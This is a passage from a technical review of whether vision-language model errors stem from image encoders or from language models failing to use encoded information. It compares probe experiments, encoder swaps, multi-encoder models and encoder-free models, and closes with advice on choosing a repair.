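| Attention probe, encoder output | 61.7% | 44.7% |
| Token-sum probe, encoder output | 77.0% | 37.3% |
| Attention probe, connector output | 65.0% | not tested |
| The model after training only its language model | 68.6% | not tested |

A baseline that always predicted the average count for each colour got no object right, so these scores aren't due to luck. By the formula above, the connector probe succeeded on at least (65.0 − 3.0) / 97.0 = 64% of the objects that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong. The connector merges 676 tokens per view into 169, yet the attention probe did about as well after the merger as before it.

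In a separate check, shown in the last row of the table, the designers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B's language model on the same 800 objects while keeping the encoder and connector frozen. The language model received the same vectors as before, but its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. So for about two thirds of the objects, the original model's input already contained the information needed for a correct answer.

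The attention probe on the connector's output scored 28.0%, 49.7% and 65.0% with 200, 400 and 800 training objects. Accuracy was still rising, so some of the remaining third may also be readable. The token-sum probe's 77.0% supports this for the encoder's output. But no probe came close to 100%, and the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder omitted a block or a colour in some of those images.

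Fine-tuning taught the language model less than its score suggests. The fine-tuned model was also asked which colours were most common, a question it could answer from the counts alone. It answered 35.0% of these questions correctly from the images and 74.2% when given its own counts as text. On objects where its counts were perfect, it answered 40.8% correctly from the images and 99.4% from the text. The model had learned to extract the counts when asked for them in the trained format, but it often did not use them for a closely related question.

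### The same low scores in two model families

The block test included six Qwen3.5 models and four Gemma 4 models. Both families almost never got all the colour counts right (0.5% and 1.2% on average) and did no better at describing how two objects differ (0.3% and 0.0%). The test's designers compared the released image encoders and group both with the SigLIP 2 family, although the origin of Gemma 4's encoder is undisclosed. Qwen3.5's encoder is close to the original design, while Gemma 4's keeps the basic layout but changes several components inside each layer.

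For the colour counts, the designers' probes showed that both encoders contained the information for many of the objects that the models got wrong. This is evidence against the shared encoder design as the explanation for those errors, though the designers acknowledge that it could in principle explain shared failures.

The case is weaker for Gemma than for Qwen. Gemma 4 31B's best probe succeeded on at least (44.7 − 4.0) / 96.0 = 42% of the objects that the model got wrong, which may leave more than half of them unexplained. Nobody probed its connector either, so some of the counts may not have reached its language model.

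Both families averaged exactly 58.0% on a question about whether an object's silhouette is symmetrical. Always answering "False" would give the same score, so the match does not reflect visual ability.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family supports the same conclusion. Linear probes estimated the number of blocks, colours and visible storeys about as well from the smallest encoders as from the largest. Yet Qwen3.5's own accuracy on the number of colours rose from 6.0% with 0.8 billion parameters to 45.2% with 27 billion. The larger models seem to have made better use of information that even the small encoders supplied.

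### Readouts that need no training

Training on 800 labelled objects could have taught the probe a skill that the encoder doesn't provide. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Hidden in plain sight* by using readouts that need no training. In one task, a dot marks a point in the first image and four lettered dots mark points in the second. The readout compares the patch token under the first dot with those under the other four and picks the most similar.

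They used this method to match points that show the same spot in a scene, the same part of an animal or object, or parts with the same function, such as handles. They used similar comparisons to match artistic styles and to find which of three or four images shows a different object. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, needed a trained readout.

They compared the readouts with multimodal models built on the same frozen encoders. They also gave the models a blank image to see how well the models did without visual information. The table shows accuracy for CLIP and DINOv2.

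| Task | Chance | CLIP readout | Model with CLIP | Same model, blank image | DINOv2 readout | Model with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot in a scene | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Same part | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Same function | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Depth | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Artistic style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
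| Different object | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

On four of the six tasks, adding the image changed the CLIP-based model's accuracy by about two points or less. The distribution of its answers was also similar with and without the image, and strongly favored certain letters. InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, showed the same kind of drop from readout to answer.

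The comparison somewhat favors the readout. On the matching tasks, the readout receives the positions of the dots, while the model has to find the dots, read their letters and relate the two images before it can compare anything. Part of the gap may come from those extra steps. Errors in those steps would still arise after the encoder, unless the encoder fails to represent the small dots and letters.

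Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models went wrong by repeating the readouts on the connector's output and throughout the language model. Accuracy generally held up until the last layer, where it sometimes fell sharply. They also trained up to ten extra input vectors per task to act as an ideal prompt, but most of the gap remained.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model produced the largest gains on most tasks and most reduced the preference for certain answer letters. For the task of matching spots in a scene, the distance between the model's mix of answers and the correct mix, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, started at 0.494. It fell to 0.121 after fine-tuning the language model and to 0.364 after fine-tuning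 the connector, but was 0.500 after fine-tuning the encoder.

This agrees with the result for coloured blocks, but the experiment identifies the easiest part to repair, which may not be the part causing the errors. A language model can learn to compensate for an awkward encoder, and the same number of parameters may help more in one network than in another. Still, together with the readouts, the experiment is strong evidence that the language model was the main obstacle on these tasks.

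### Estimating the share of use failures

The studies described so far show that use failures happen, sometimes on nearly every image, but not how common they are when models answer ordinary questions about photographs. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Encoded but Unused* for questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 photographs.

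Their probe uses the image tokens inside the language model. At each layer, it applies the model's own output step to the tokens that cover the object, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. The score is the fraction of competing words that rank below the correct one. If the traffic light is red and "red" ranks above six of eight other colours at some token, the score there is 6/8 = 0.75. A small classifier combines the scores from all layers to determine whether evidence for "red" is present. In these models the image tokens come before the question, so they contain no information from it that could reveal the answer.

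A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The combined probe scored 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen, where 1 means always ranking true descriptions above false ones.

The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues use these figures to estimate the share of errors that are use failures. Since the probe sometimes detects evidence that isn't there, they also calculated a lower bound.

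The reasoning is as follows. Let e be the share of errors that are encoding failures, and let r be how often the probe correctly finds nothing when the evidence is missing. The probe finds nothing in at least e × r of all errors. For LLaVA it found nothing in 15.6%, so

e × r ≤ 0.156, and therefore e ≤ 0.156 / r.

The value of r is unknown because nobody knows in which images the evidence is missing. The researchers added enough noise to the object in each photograph to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer, then measured how often the probe found nothing. Their published bound implies a rate of about 69%. That gives e ≤ 0.156 / 0.69 ≈ 22.5%, so at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors would be use failures. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at least 61.0%.

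The bound depends on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when noise partly hides it. This assumption can fail because a network that recognises a banana may rank "yellow" highly without having encoded the colour of this particular banana. The noise hides the banana's shape as well as its colour, so it could remove a misleading clue in the original image.

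The conclusion for LLaVA holds even if the probe makes many such errors. Encoding failures would outnumber use failures only if r were below 31%, meaning that the probe reported evidence in more than 69% of the cases where none existed. For Qwen, 40% would be enough, so its result is less secure.

Both estimates cover only attributes with common names, in objects that the annotators had outlined. They may not hold for counting or spatial relations. The probe also reads the language model's layers, not the encoder's output, so in some of the errors where it finds nothing, the connector or an early layer may have lost the information.

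Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by making the language model attend more to the object in question. This fixed 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe separates two kinds of error, though three quarters of the errors attributed to the model not using the evidence remained. The method also needs someone to mark the object's location first.

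### Readable information that does not affect the answer

Two other experiments are relevant to this argument but are weaker evidence. In one, Zhang selected 83 images for which blurring the relevant region barely changed Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the encoders of six models could tell the blurred images from the originals 72–79% of the time, but the models' most probable next word changed in only 2–11% of cases.

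However, the probes detected the blur, not the answer to the question. A blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, so the model may be right not to change its answer. Zhang also chose images on which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed, which guaranteed a low rate of change for that model. Since guessing would be right half the time, the probes may have detected the blur in only about 44–58% of the images. The experiment shows that these encoders register changes that have no effect on the output, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers result.

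A probe can also find information that plays no part in the model's answer. To test for this, Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, asked three models whether certain objects appeared in photographs. In 68–91% of the models' errors, the right answer ranked first in at least one of the language model's middle layers. Zhang then replaced the vectors in those layers with vectors from other photographs, which corrected at most one in 50 wrong answers for any layer and position.

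Zhang concludes that the answer readable from the middle layers has no causal effect on the final answer, but the evidence for this is weak. The middle layers favoured the right answer in 95–100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favoured "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern, even if they contained no information about the image.

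The replacement test is also flawed, because the new vectors came from photographs that the model had answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the first photograph's. For a yes-or-no question, that is the answer the model had wrongly given for the first photograph, so the mistake would probably have persisted even if those layers fully controlled the output.

A better test is to change one property inside the network and predict which way the answer should change. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the position code in the encoder, and most answers about left and right reversed. Fine-tuning with a frozen encoder is also more convincing than a probe alone, because it shows that the language model itself can use the information.

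### Evidence that still points to the encoder

Some facts were hard to read from the encoders as well. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a similarity-based readout for matching parts with the same function scored 24.8% with SigLIP, no better than chance, and 29.5% with CLIP. A model built on either encoder would have difficulty with this task even if its language model were flawless, unless a more complex readout could find what the similarity measure missed. Fu and colleagues also note that when InternVL's encoder didn't support a task, the full model could not make up for it.

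Encoders differ on the same task, too. DINOv2's readout matched spots in a scene 81.9% of the time, compared with 53.2% for CLIP's. In the block test, probes ranked objects by their number of blocks, and the correlation with the true order was 0.44 for CLIP's averaged tokens, 0.53 for DINOv2, 0.65 for a version of DINOv2 with extra training on depth, and 0.70 for SigLIP 2. How an encoder was trained evidently affects how easily later parts of the model can extract a fact from it, even when the fact isn't missing altogether.

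The block test may also have revealed two outright encoding failures. Probes could tell almost perfectly whether an object had a column above a certain height, but did little or no better than a shuffled-label baseline at telling whether its silhouette was symmetrical or whether blocks of one colour were connected. Both properties depend on relations between distant parts of the object, which averaging the tokens tends to hide. The probes also had only about 80 training objects, which had been too few to show that colour counts were readable. Confirming either encoding failure would require repeating the test with more objects and a probe that reads individual tokens.

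A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, though the evidence gets stronger if larger training sets and more flexible probes also fail. But a large enough probe could in principle work out the answer from raw pixels, so its success would show only that the encoder had not discarded the information in the image. The attention probe on the blocks had to learn which tokens to combine and how to turn them into counts, so some of the counting ability came from the probe rather than the encoder.

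How useful the encoder's information is in practice depends on how many examples a probe needs to read it. A developer trains one language model to answer many kinds of questions and can't supply 800 examples for each. If a fact is readable only with that much training, either a clearer encoder or a better-trained language model might solve the problem. The probe's learning curve shows how hard the fact is to read. If a simple probe needs only 50 examples, a general-purpose language model should be able to use the fact, and the encoder is probably not the cause of the error. If the probe needs thousands, the encoder is partly the cause, even though it passed the information on.

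### Why language models leave information unused

In most of these models, the encoder processes the image before the question plays any role. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that this order causes the "blindness", since an encoder given the question could focus on the gap between the circles. Their own probes weaken this explanation, because the encoder had recorded the gap even without the question. The order could still matter indirectly, because the language model has to find the few relevant tokens among hundreds. The attention patterns that Fu and colleagues examined fit this account. After they fine-tuned the language model, it attended more to the marked points, mainly in its fourth to sixth layers.

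Another explanation is that the two networks' representations are misaligned. The connector learns to place image vectors where the language model can interpret them, but it learns this from captions and questions about images. The language model may not have learned to interpret the direction that separates "overlapping" from "nearly touching", although a probe can find it easily. This would explain why a little training on the task helps so much. It would also explain why a language model can extract colour counts and then fail to name the most common colour, if training teaches it to interpret those vectors for only one question.

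However, misalignment can't explain every use failure. Veikherman and colleagues' probe uses the model's own output step to turn image tokens into words. When "red" ranks above the other colours in the probe's output, the information is already in a form close to the language model's vocabulary, but the model still sometimes answers "green".

A related idea is that language models rely on things that have names. Captions train both the encoder and the connector to represent whatever people mention, and the language model then works in words. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues point out that even people would struggle to describe the exact size and position of a circle on a blank canvas. Similarly, most points on an object have no name, and the models did no better than guessing when matching points between two images. The block test also provides some support, because the fine-tuned model could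 name the most common colour almost perfectly once it had the counts in writing.

But names aren't sufficient, since the colours of the blocks have names, and so do the attributes in the traffic-light questions, where most errors still seem to be use failures. A direct test would compare shapes that have common names with shapes that don't, chosen so that probes read both sets equally well from the encoder. If names matter, the model should do better on the named shapes. None of the experiments described here matched named and unnamed facts in this way.

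The language model's biases can also outweigh the visual information it receives, as they did in *NaturalBench*. The models that Fu and colleagues tested favored the same answer letters with or without an image.

Finally, the language model may have had too little training on close cases. The probes trained on widely separated circles failed on circles that nearly touched, even though the encoder's output contained enough information for a perfect score. A language model trained mostly on photographs in which the answer is obvious could fail for the same reason. More training doesn't always help, however. Bunny gained little from fine-tuning on two-circle images, but the BlindTest researchers did not probe its encoder to find out whether the information was there to learn from.

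## Replacing, combining or retraining the encoder

A probe can show that an encoder's output contains a fact, but not that a different encoder would lead to better answers. Testing this directly means changing the encoder, keeping the language model, connector design and training data the same, and asking the same questions again. If the old encoder caused a failure, a suitable replacement should remove it, so the experiment tests both the diagnosis and the repair.

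Replacing the encoder doesn't conclusively show whether it caused a model's failures. The score may improve even if the old encoder captured the necessary information, because the new one may present it in a form that is easier to use. If the score doesn't change, both encoders may have the same weakness. The evidence against the encoder explanation is strongest when the same failures persist across several encoders with unrelated training.

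Totals can also mislead. Suppose a new encoder raises the number of correct MMVP pairs from 37 to 42. It may have fixed five pairs and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 20. If f is the number of pairs fixed and b the number broken, a simple test of whether the change is more than luck is

z = (f − b) / √(f + b).

This gives 2.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and chance alone often produces values below 2. A tester should therefore publish f and b as well as the totals.

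### Adding DINOv2 features to CLIP's

*Eyes Wide Shut?* followed its diagnosis with a repair called mixture of features, which gives LLaVA the output of DINOv2 as well as CLIP. In the additive version, both encoders process the same 224-pixel image and produce 256 patch tokens each. For every patch i, the software adds the two tokens in fixed proportions,

zᵢ = (1 − s) cᵢ + s dᵢ,

where cᵢ comes from CLIP, dᵢ comes from DINOv2 and s is DINOv2's share. The connector then processes the sum. The researchers trained a separate model for each of seven shares. They measured pair accuracy on MMVP and used LLaVA's own benchmark to score how well each model followed instructions.

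| DINOv2's share | MMVP pairs right | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 0.75 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 13.4% | 68.5 |

The gain on MMVP is large relative to the starting score, but even the best mixture scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the gain may come from the model guessing where it previously gave the same answer to both questions in a pair. Measuring accuracy on individual questions would show whether that happened.

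The LLaVA model that used only DINOv2 got 13.4% of MMVP's pairs right, even though MMVP contains only pairs that DINOv2 separates widely, which should give it an advantage. LLaVA evidently often failed to use differences that were clear in the encoder's outputs. One likely reason is that DINOv2 never learned from text, so LLaVA's small training set had to teach the connector the whole relation between DINOv2's features and words. That would also explain why instruction following got worse.

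Interleaving keeps the encoders' unlike features separate instead of adding them together. Each encoder has its own connector, and the language model receives the converted tokens in the order c₁, d₁, c₂, d₂ and so on. The two tokens for each patch stay next to each other, but the number of image tokens doubles. With the original LLaVA at 224 pixels, interleaving raised MMVP accuracy from 5.5% to 16.7% and the instruction-following score from 81.8 to 82.8. Extra tokens alone probably don't explain the MMVP gain, since CLIP at 336 pixels, with 576 tokens, reached only 6.0%.

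The benefit was much smaller with LLaVA-1.5:

| Model | Image size | Image tokens | MMVP pairs right | Instruction following | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 pixels | 576 | 24.7% | 84.7 | 61.3 |
| Interleaved | 224 pixels | 512 | 28.0% | 82.7 | 55.3 |
| Interleaved | 336 pixels | 1,152 | 31.3% | 81.8 | 58.7 |

The increase from 24.7% to 28.0% is five pairs, and the two models also differ in image size and token count. At equal image size the gain is ten pairs, but the language model receives twice as many tokens. Scores on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, fell in both versions. Replacing DINOv2 with MAE, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, gave 27.3% at 224 pixels, one pair fewer than DINOv2, so the gain doesn't seem specific to DINOv2.

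In the same tables, MMVP accuracy rises from 6.0% for the original LLaVA to 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5, a bigger gain than any mixture of features produced. Both models use the same encoder, CLIP at 336 pixels, but they have different connectors, training data and versions of the language model.

### Swapping one encoder for another

In *BRAVE*, Kar, Tonioni and colleagues (2024) built eight models that differ only in their vision encoder. They kept each encoder frozen and used a connector to compress its output into 32 vectors for the language model FlanT5-XL. They trained the connector on 100 million image–text pairs, then fine-tuned the connector and the language model on questions about images.

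| Encoder | What it learned from | MMVP pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | Matching captions | 15.3% |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | Matching captions | 22.0% |
| SigLIP-G/14 | Matching captions | 24.0% |
| SILC-G/16 | Matching captions and matching crops of an image | 24.0% |
| EVA-CLIP-g | Predicting CLIP's features for hidden patches | 27.3% |
| ViT-G | Category labels | 20.7% |
| ViT-e | Category labels | 25.3% |
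| DINOv2-L/14 | Images only | 22.0% |

OpenAI's CLIP did worst, as expected, since the pairs were chosen to confuse a version of it. The other seven encoders got between 31 and 41 pairs right, and guessing would get 37 or 38. Equally good encoders could differ that much by chance. Encoders trained without captions did no better than those trained with them. The encoder with the highest score was trained to predict CLIP's features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that encoders derived from CLIP inherit its failures on these pairs.

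The eight models also share a possible bottleneck after the encoder. CLIP-L/14 produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for each image, and the connector reduces them to 32 vectors of 768, or about 9% as many numbers. If this step loses small details, all eight models will do badly on MMVP whatever their encoders provide. A connector that outputs more numbers might reveal differences between the encoders that this experiment hides.

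*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* compared training methods more strictly by using one encoder architecture and one collection of web images. One encoder learned by matching images to captions, two by predicting captions, and one by WebSSL, which uses images without text. The researchers then trained each encoder further as part of a multimodal model. When the initial encoder training took 7.4% or 15% of the total computation, all four models answered image questions about as well as a fifth model, whose encoder started from random weights. Learning from captions therefore neither clearly hurt nor clearly helped. However, the later joint training may have erased earlier differences, and an average over 16 tests could hide a weakness in one skill, such as judging direction.

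Encoders make a large difference in some comparisons. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) swapped frozen encoders in a LLaVA-type model while keeping the same language model, training examples, image size (224 pixels) and number of image tokens (196). All the encoders had learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs. They mainly compared ordinary vision transformers, in which every patch draws on every other, with VMamba, a state-space model that passes information from patch to patch along the grid in several directions.

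The smallest VMamba scored 39.2 on finding objects from a description, compared with 17.8 for a vision transformer of similar size. Their scores were closer on questions about images (62.1 and 57.3) and on TallyQA, a counting test (54.6 and 49.0). Both scored about 12 on reading text without help from a text-recognition program. So changing only the encoder can more than double the score for locating objects while barely affecting the score for reading text. None of these encoders had learned from captions, so caption training can't be the only reason some encoders support location poorly.

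This study also shows how swapping encoders can suggest the wrong cause. ViTDet-B and ViTDet-L are two sizes of an encoder trained to detect objects, but the larger ViTDet-L scored 13.1 on location while ViTDet-B scored 43.7. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla could repair such collapses by adjusting how the encoder connects to the language model, including the image's resolution and shape. A builder who had tried only ViTDet-L would have blamed the encoder for a problem in how it was set up.

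Models with different encoders can also make different kinds of error even when their overall quality is similar. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 10,000 sets of an image, a true caption and a caption with one deliberate mistake. A model failed if it assigned the false caption a higher probability. Models made fewer mistakes about which objects were present with CLIP, about colour and actions with DINOv2, and about text with Vary, an encoder trained to recognise text. This is some of the best evidence that a model's errors depend on its encoder, but it only shows which types of error are common. Two models can both be weak on colour without failing on the same images.

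### Using several encoders at once

If encoders have different strengths, a model that uses several should have fewer blind spots. Kar and colleagues combined five of their eight encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP, and reached 42.0% on MMVP, compared with 27.3% for the best single encoder. The combined model got 22 more pairs right, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. But it also passed 160 vectors to the language model instead of 32 and had an extra stage of training on larger images. The proper comparison would be a single encoder with 160 vectors and the same extra stage.

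*Cambrian-1* (2024) focused on the choice of encoder and tested more than 20 in multimodal models. Its connector, the Spatial Vision Aggregator, combines high-resolution features from several encoders by location and reduces the number of tokens, so the language model does not have to process every encoder's full output.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, then tested how much such models depend on each encoder. They replaced one encoder's output with zeros and measured the relative loss of accuracy,

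uᵢ = (accuracy with all encoders − accuracy without encoder i) / accuracy with all encoders.

In the 8-billion-parameter Cambrian-1, which has four encoders, removing SigLIP raised accuracy on vision-centred tests by 16%. The best combination of three encoders scored about 3.5% higher overall than all four. In the interleaved LLaVA-1.5 from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the values of u for the two encoders differed by 81 percentage points on reading text and charts, but by only 7 on questions that require knowledge. That model evidently relied on one encoder, presumably CLIP, for reading.

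A loss of accuracy after this kind of removal is ambiguous, because the model never received blocks of zeros in training and may simply have been disrupted. A gain is harder to explain that way, and suggests that the extra encoder was interfering with the others or that the connector had not learned when to ignore it. In the work on captions with deliberate mistakes, simply adding or joining features from different encoders also often gave worse results than using one encoder. Its proposed solution, VisionWeaver, uses CLIP's summary vector to set the weight of each of the other encoders for each image.

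### Retraining a CLIP encoder

A builder can instead keep CLIP and train it further. In one approach, an image generator tries to recreate an image from CLIP's features, and training adjusts CLIP to make the copy more accurate, which requires details that captions leave out. Wang and colleagues' lighter retraining averaged 24.2% on MMVP-VLM, and they acknowledge higher reported scores for the same CLIP model from three generator-based methods (DIVA, GenHancer and un²CLIP).

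However, MMVP-VLM tests CLIP by itself, and a better CLIP doesn't necessarily make a better multimodal model. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) retrained the CLIP encoder used by LLaVA-1.5 and put it back into the model. MMVP accuracy rose from 23.3% to 24.7%, a gain of two pairs. It reached 34.0%, a gain of 16 pairs over the original model, only when the researchers also fine-tuned the language model.

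The language model may have needed to adapt before it could use the improved features. But fine-tuning might have produced much of the gain even with the original encoder. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing both the original and new encoders before and after the same fine-tuning of the language model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*. They first tested CLIP on choosing the right caption for a chart from a set of similar ones. It scored 25.5%, hardly above the 21.3% expected from guessing. They then trained it on about 8 million samples, mostly from chart datasets, with deliberately wrong captions such as one that changed 76.3% to 40.6%. This raised its score to 51.4%.

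The researchers used both encoders in LLaVA-type models. They kept the encoders frozen and fine-tuned the connector and language model on 250,000 chart examples. The table gives average accuracy on chart questions and, separately, accuracy on FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about simple charts.

| Model | Encoder | Average | FigureQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, no chart training | Original CLIP | 25.9% | 51.2% |
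| 13B, after chart training | Original CLIP | 53.2% | 78.4% |
| 13B, after chart training | Retrained CLIP | 56.0% | 86.2% |
| 3.8B, after chart training | Original CLIP | 49.4% | 72.1% |
| 3.8B, after chart training | Retrained CLIP | 54.1% | 85.0% |

Training the larger model on charts with the original encoder added 27.3 points, and changing the encoder added another 2.8. CLIP by itself scored 48.6% on FigureQA, slightly worse than guessing, but a trained language model using the same frozen encoder reached 78.4%. CLIP's ability to match images with captions was again a poor measure of the information in its encoder's output.

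Retraining the encoder still removed about 36% of the larger model's remaining errors on FigureQA and 46% of the smaller model's. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute such gains to information that the original CLIP failed to encode. CLIP may instead have encoded the information in a form that was hard to extract. This would also fit the larger benefit for the smaller language model, because a weaker model may need a clearer representation. Updating the original CLIP during fine-tuning raised the larger model's average by only 0.4 points, so the encoder's separate training with difficult captions seems to have been important.

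SigLIP 2 builds some of these ideas into its main training. Comparisons with models that have no pretrained encoder provide useful evidence of what its weights contribute.

### Models without a pretrained encoder as a control

If multimodal models fail because they reuse CLIP-type encoders, a model that learns vision from raw pixels should not have those failures, though it may have others. A comparison of the two kinds of model also has to account for training time, because the model trained from pixels must first learn what a pretrained encoder already provides.

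*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* measured this head start. The researchers gave models the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a uniform grey image. Let L be the model's average loss on the text in each case, meaning the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. They define

layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real).

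Shuffling the patches keeps their contents but destroys their arrangement, so this difference measures how much the arrangement helps. A difference of 0.70 means the correct arrangement multiplies the probability of the right token by e⁰·⁷⁰, or about two, on average.

On images of documents, a small language model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder had 0.70 units of layout information after 40 billion training tokens, while the same model without an encoder had 0.06. The real image raised accuracy on the digits in answers from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it. On shuffled images, the two models had nearly equal losses for five of six image types. SigLIP 2 therefore helped mainly with how parts of an image fit together, which caption matching supposedly neglects.

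The gap between models with and without a pretrained encoder narrows with more training. Public models without one, including Gemma 4 12B, scored 0.53 to 0.76 on the same documents, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. LLaVA-1.5 scored only 0.19, though its 336-pixel images make small print hard to read regardless of how its CLIP encoder was trained.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Scalability of Simplicity*, found a similar trend with SAIL, a single transformer that processes both pixels and text. SAIL started well behind a LLaVA-type model and came close after 512 million training images, but still trailed the best models with encoders in some areas. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, predict that models with and without an encoder reach the same loss at about 10²² operations, which is less than the estimated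 computation for training the SigLIP 2 encoder.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* found less support for removing the encoder altogether. At budgets above 10²² operations, its models without an encoder were still behind those with one on questions about images, even when the researchers added 0.4 billion parameters to the language model to compensate. The gap closed when they either trained an encoder from random weights or gave the language model's early layers extra parameters used only for image tokens. The improvement came from reserving parameters for vision, whether or not those parameters came from a pretrained encoder.

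On MMVP, this study's model without an encoder answered 50.3% of single questions correctly, which is chance level, and 60.7% when given ten times the computation. It failed on CLIP-blind pairs even though it had never used CLIP. This is weak evidence about what causes failures in better models, since a model with too little training will fail on almost anything.

The most useful control is a pair of Meta models described by Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Tuna-2*. Both start from the same 7-billion-parameter language model and use the same main training data. Tuna-R has a SigLIP 2 encoder, while Tuna-2 converts patches of pixels directly into the language model's input. Early in training, Tuna-R did better. The final scores were:

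| Test | Tuna-R, with SigLIP 2 | Tuna-2, no encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP, single questions | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| CountBench, counting objects | 77.8% | 81.7% |
| V*, finding small details | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| OCRBench, reading text | 78.3% | 79.7% |

Tuna-2, which does without the SigLIP 2 encoder used in Tuna-R, scored higher than Tuna-R on nine of the 12 tests of image understanding, lower on two and the same on one. The differences are mostly small. On MMVP, Tuna-2 got 68 of the 300 questions wrong and Tuna-R got 76 wrong, a gap that could be luck. Removing the encoder seems to have helped slightly, but if reusing it were the main cause of Tuna-R's errors, removing it should have eliminated far more of them.

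Tuna-2 may have caught up with its counterpart because most of its image data trained it to generate pictures, which requires learning details that text may never mention. The models in *Unbundling* learned only to predict text, and they did not catch up with their counterparts. However, the two studies also differ in scale and starting weights.

It is still unknown whether models with and without encoders fail on the same items. The total scores for Tuna-R and Tuna-2 don't show whether the two models missed the same MMVP questions, and no BlindTest scores seem to have been published for a model without a pretrained encoder. An easy first step would be to generate new BlindTest images and test Gemma 4 12B and a Gemma 4 model with an encoder on them, although those models differ in size.

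Even matching errors would not prove that the items are inherently hard for machines, because the errors could come from shared training text. *Unbundling*, for example, trained its models on captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has an image encoder. Still, reuse of encoders can't be the only reason multimodal models fail on MMVP.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on where probes find the information and how much training they need to read it.

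| Repair | Sign that favours it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the language model to use what it receives | A probe on the connector's output succeeds where the model fails | Labelled examples, and a risk that the skill stays limited to the trained question format |
| Train the present encoder further | Probes succeed only after thousands of examples, or accuracy levels off however long the language model trains | A large set of images with precise captions, and new training for the connector and language model |
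| Use another encoder | Its output supports a simple probe on facts that probes can't read from the present encoder at the same image size | Repeating the multimodal training, and possible losses on other tasks |
| Use two encoders | Each supports probes on facts that the other does not | More computation for every image, often more tokens, and a connector that must learn when to use which |

Training the language model is usually the best first experiment, because it leaves the encoder unchanged and needs relatively little data. The chart study used 250,000 examples for this step, compared with about 8 million for retraining CLIP. Training the language model also produced the largest gains on most tasks when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each part of a model separately. If accuracy keeps rising as the language model gets more examples, the developer doesn't need to change the encoder yet.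 The test set should include related questions in other formats, to check whether the model has learned only the format it was trained on.

Retraining the encoder makes more sense for a specialised product, such as a chart reader, than for a general assistant. Charts differ from most web photographs, and a program can write precise captions from the data behind them. For a general assistant, improving one kind of detail may harm others, so the developer has to retest ordinary recognition and reading. The larger gains of the 3.8-billion-parameter chart model suggest that a clearer encoder helps more when the language model is small.

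It is easy to add a second encoder and overestimate how much it helps. In the redundancy study, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with five encoders took about 95 hours of A100 time, and removing three of the encoders cut training time by about a third while keeping at least 94% of the performance. Before committing to the extra compute, a builder should compare the two-encoder model with one whose single encoder supplies the same number of tokens. Switching off each encoder in turn on the target task will show whether the model uses both.

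Dropping the encoder is realistic only for a developer who can pay for pretraining on hundreds of millions of images. A smaller team would lose the benefit of the encoder's pretraining and would probably get a worse model.

MMVP alone is a poor test of any change to the encoder, because its image pairs were chosen to confuse CLIP. The builder should also search for pairs that confuse the new encoder, and test the model with the old and new encoders on both sets.
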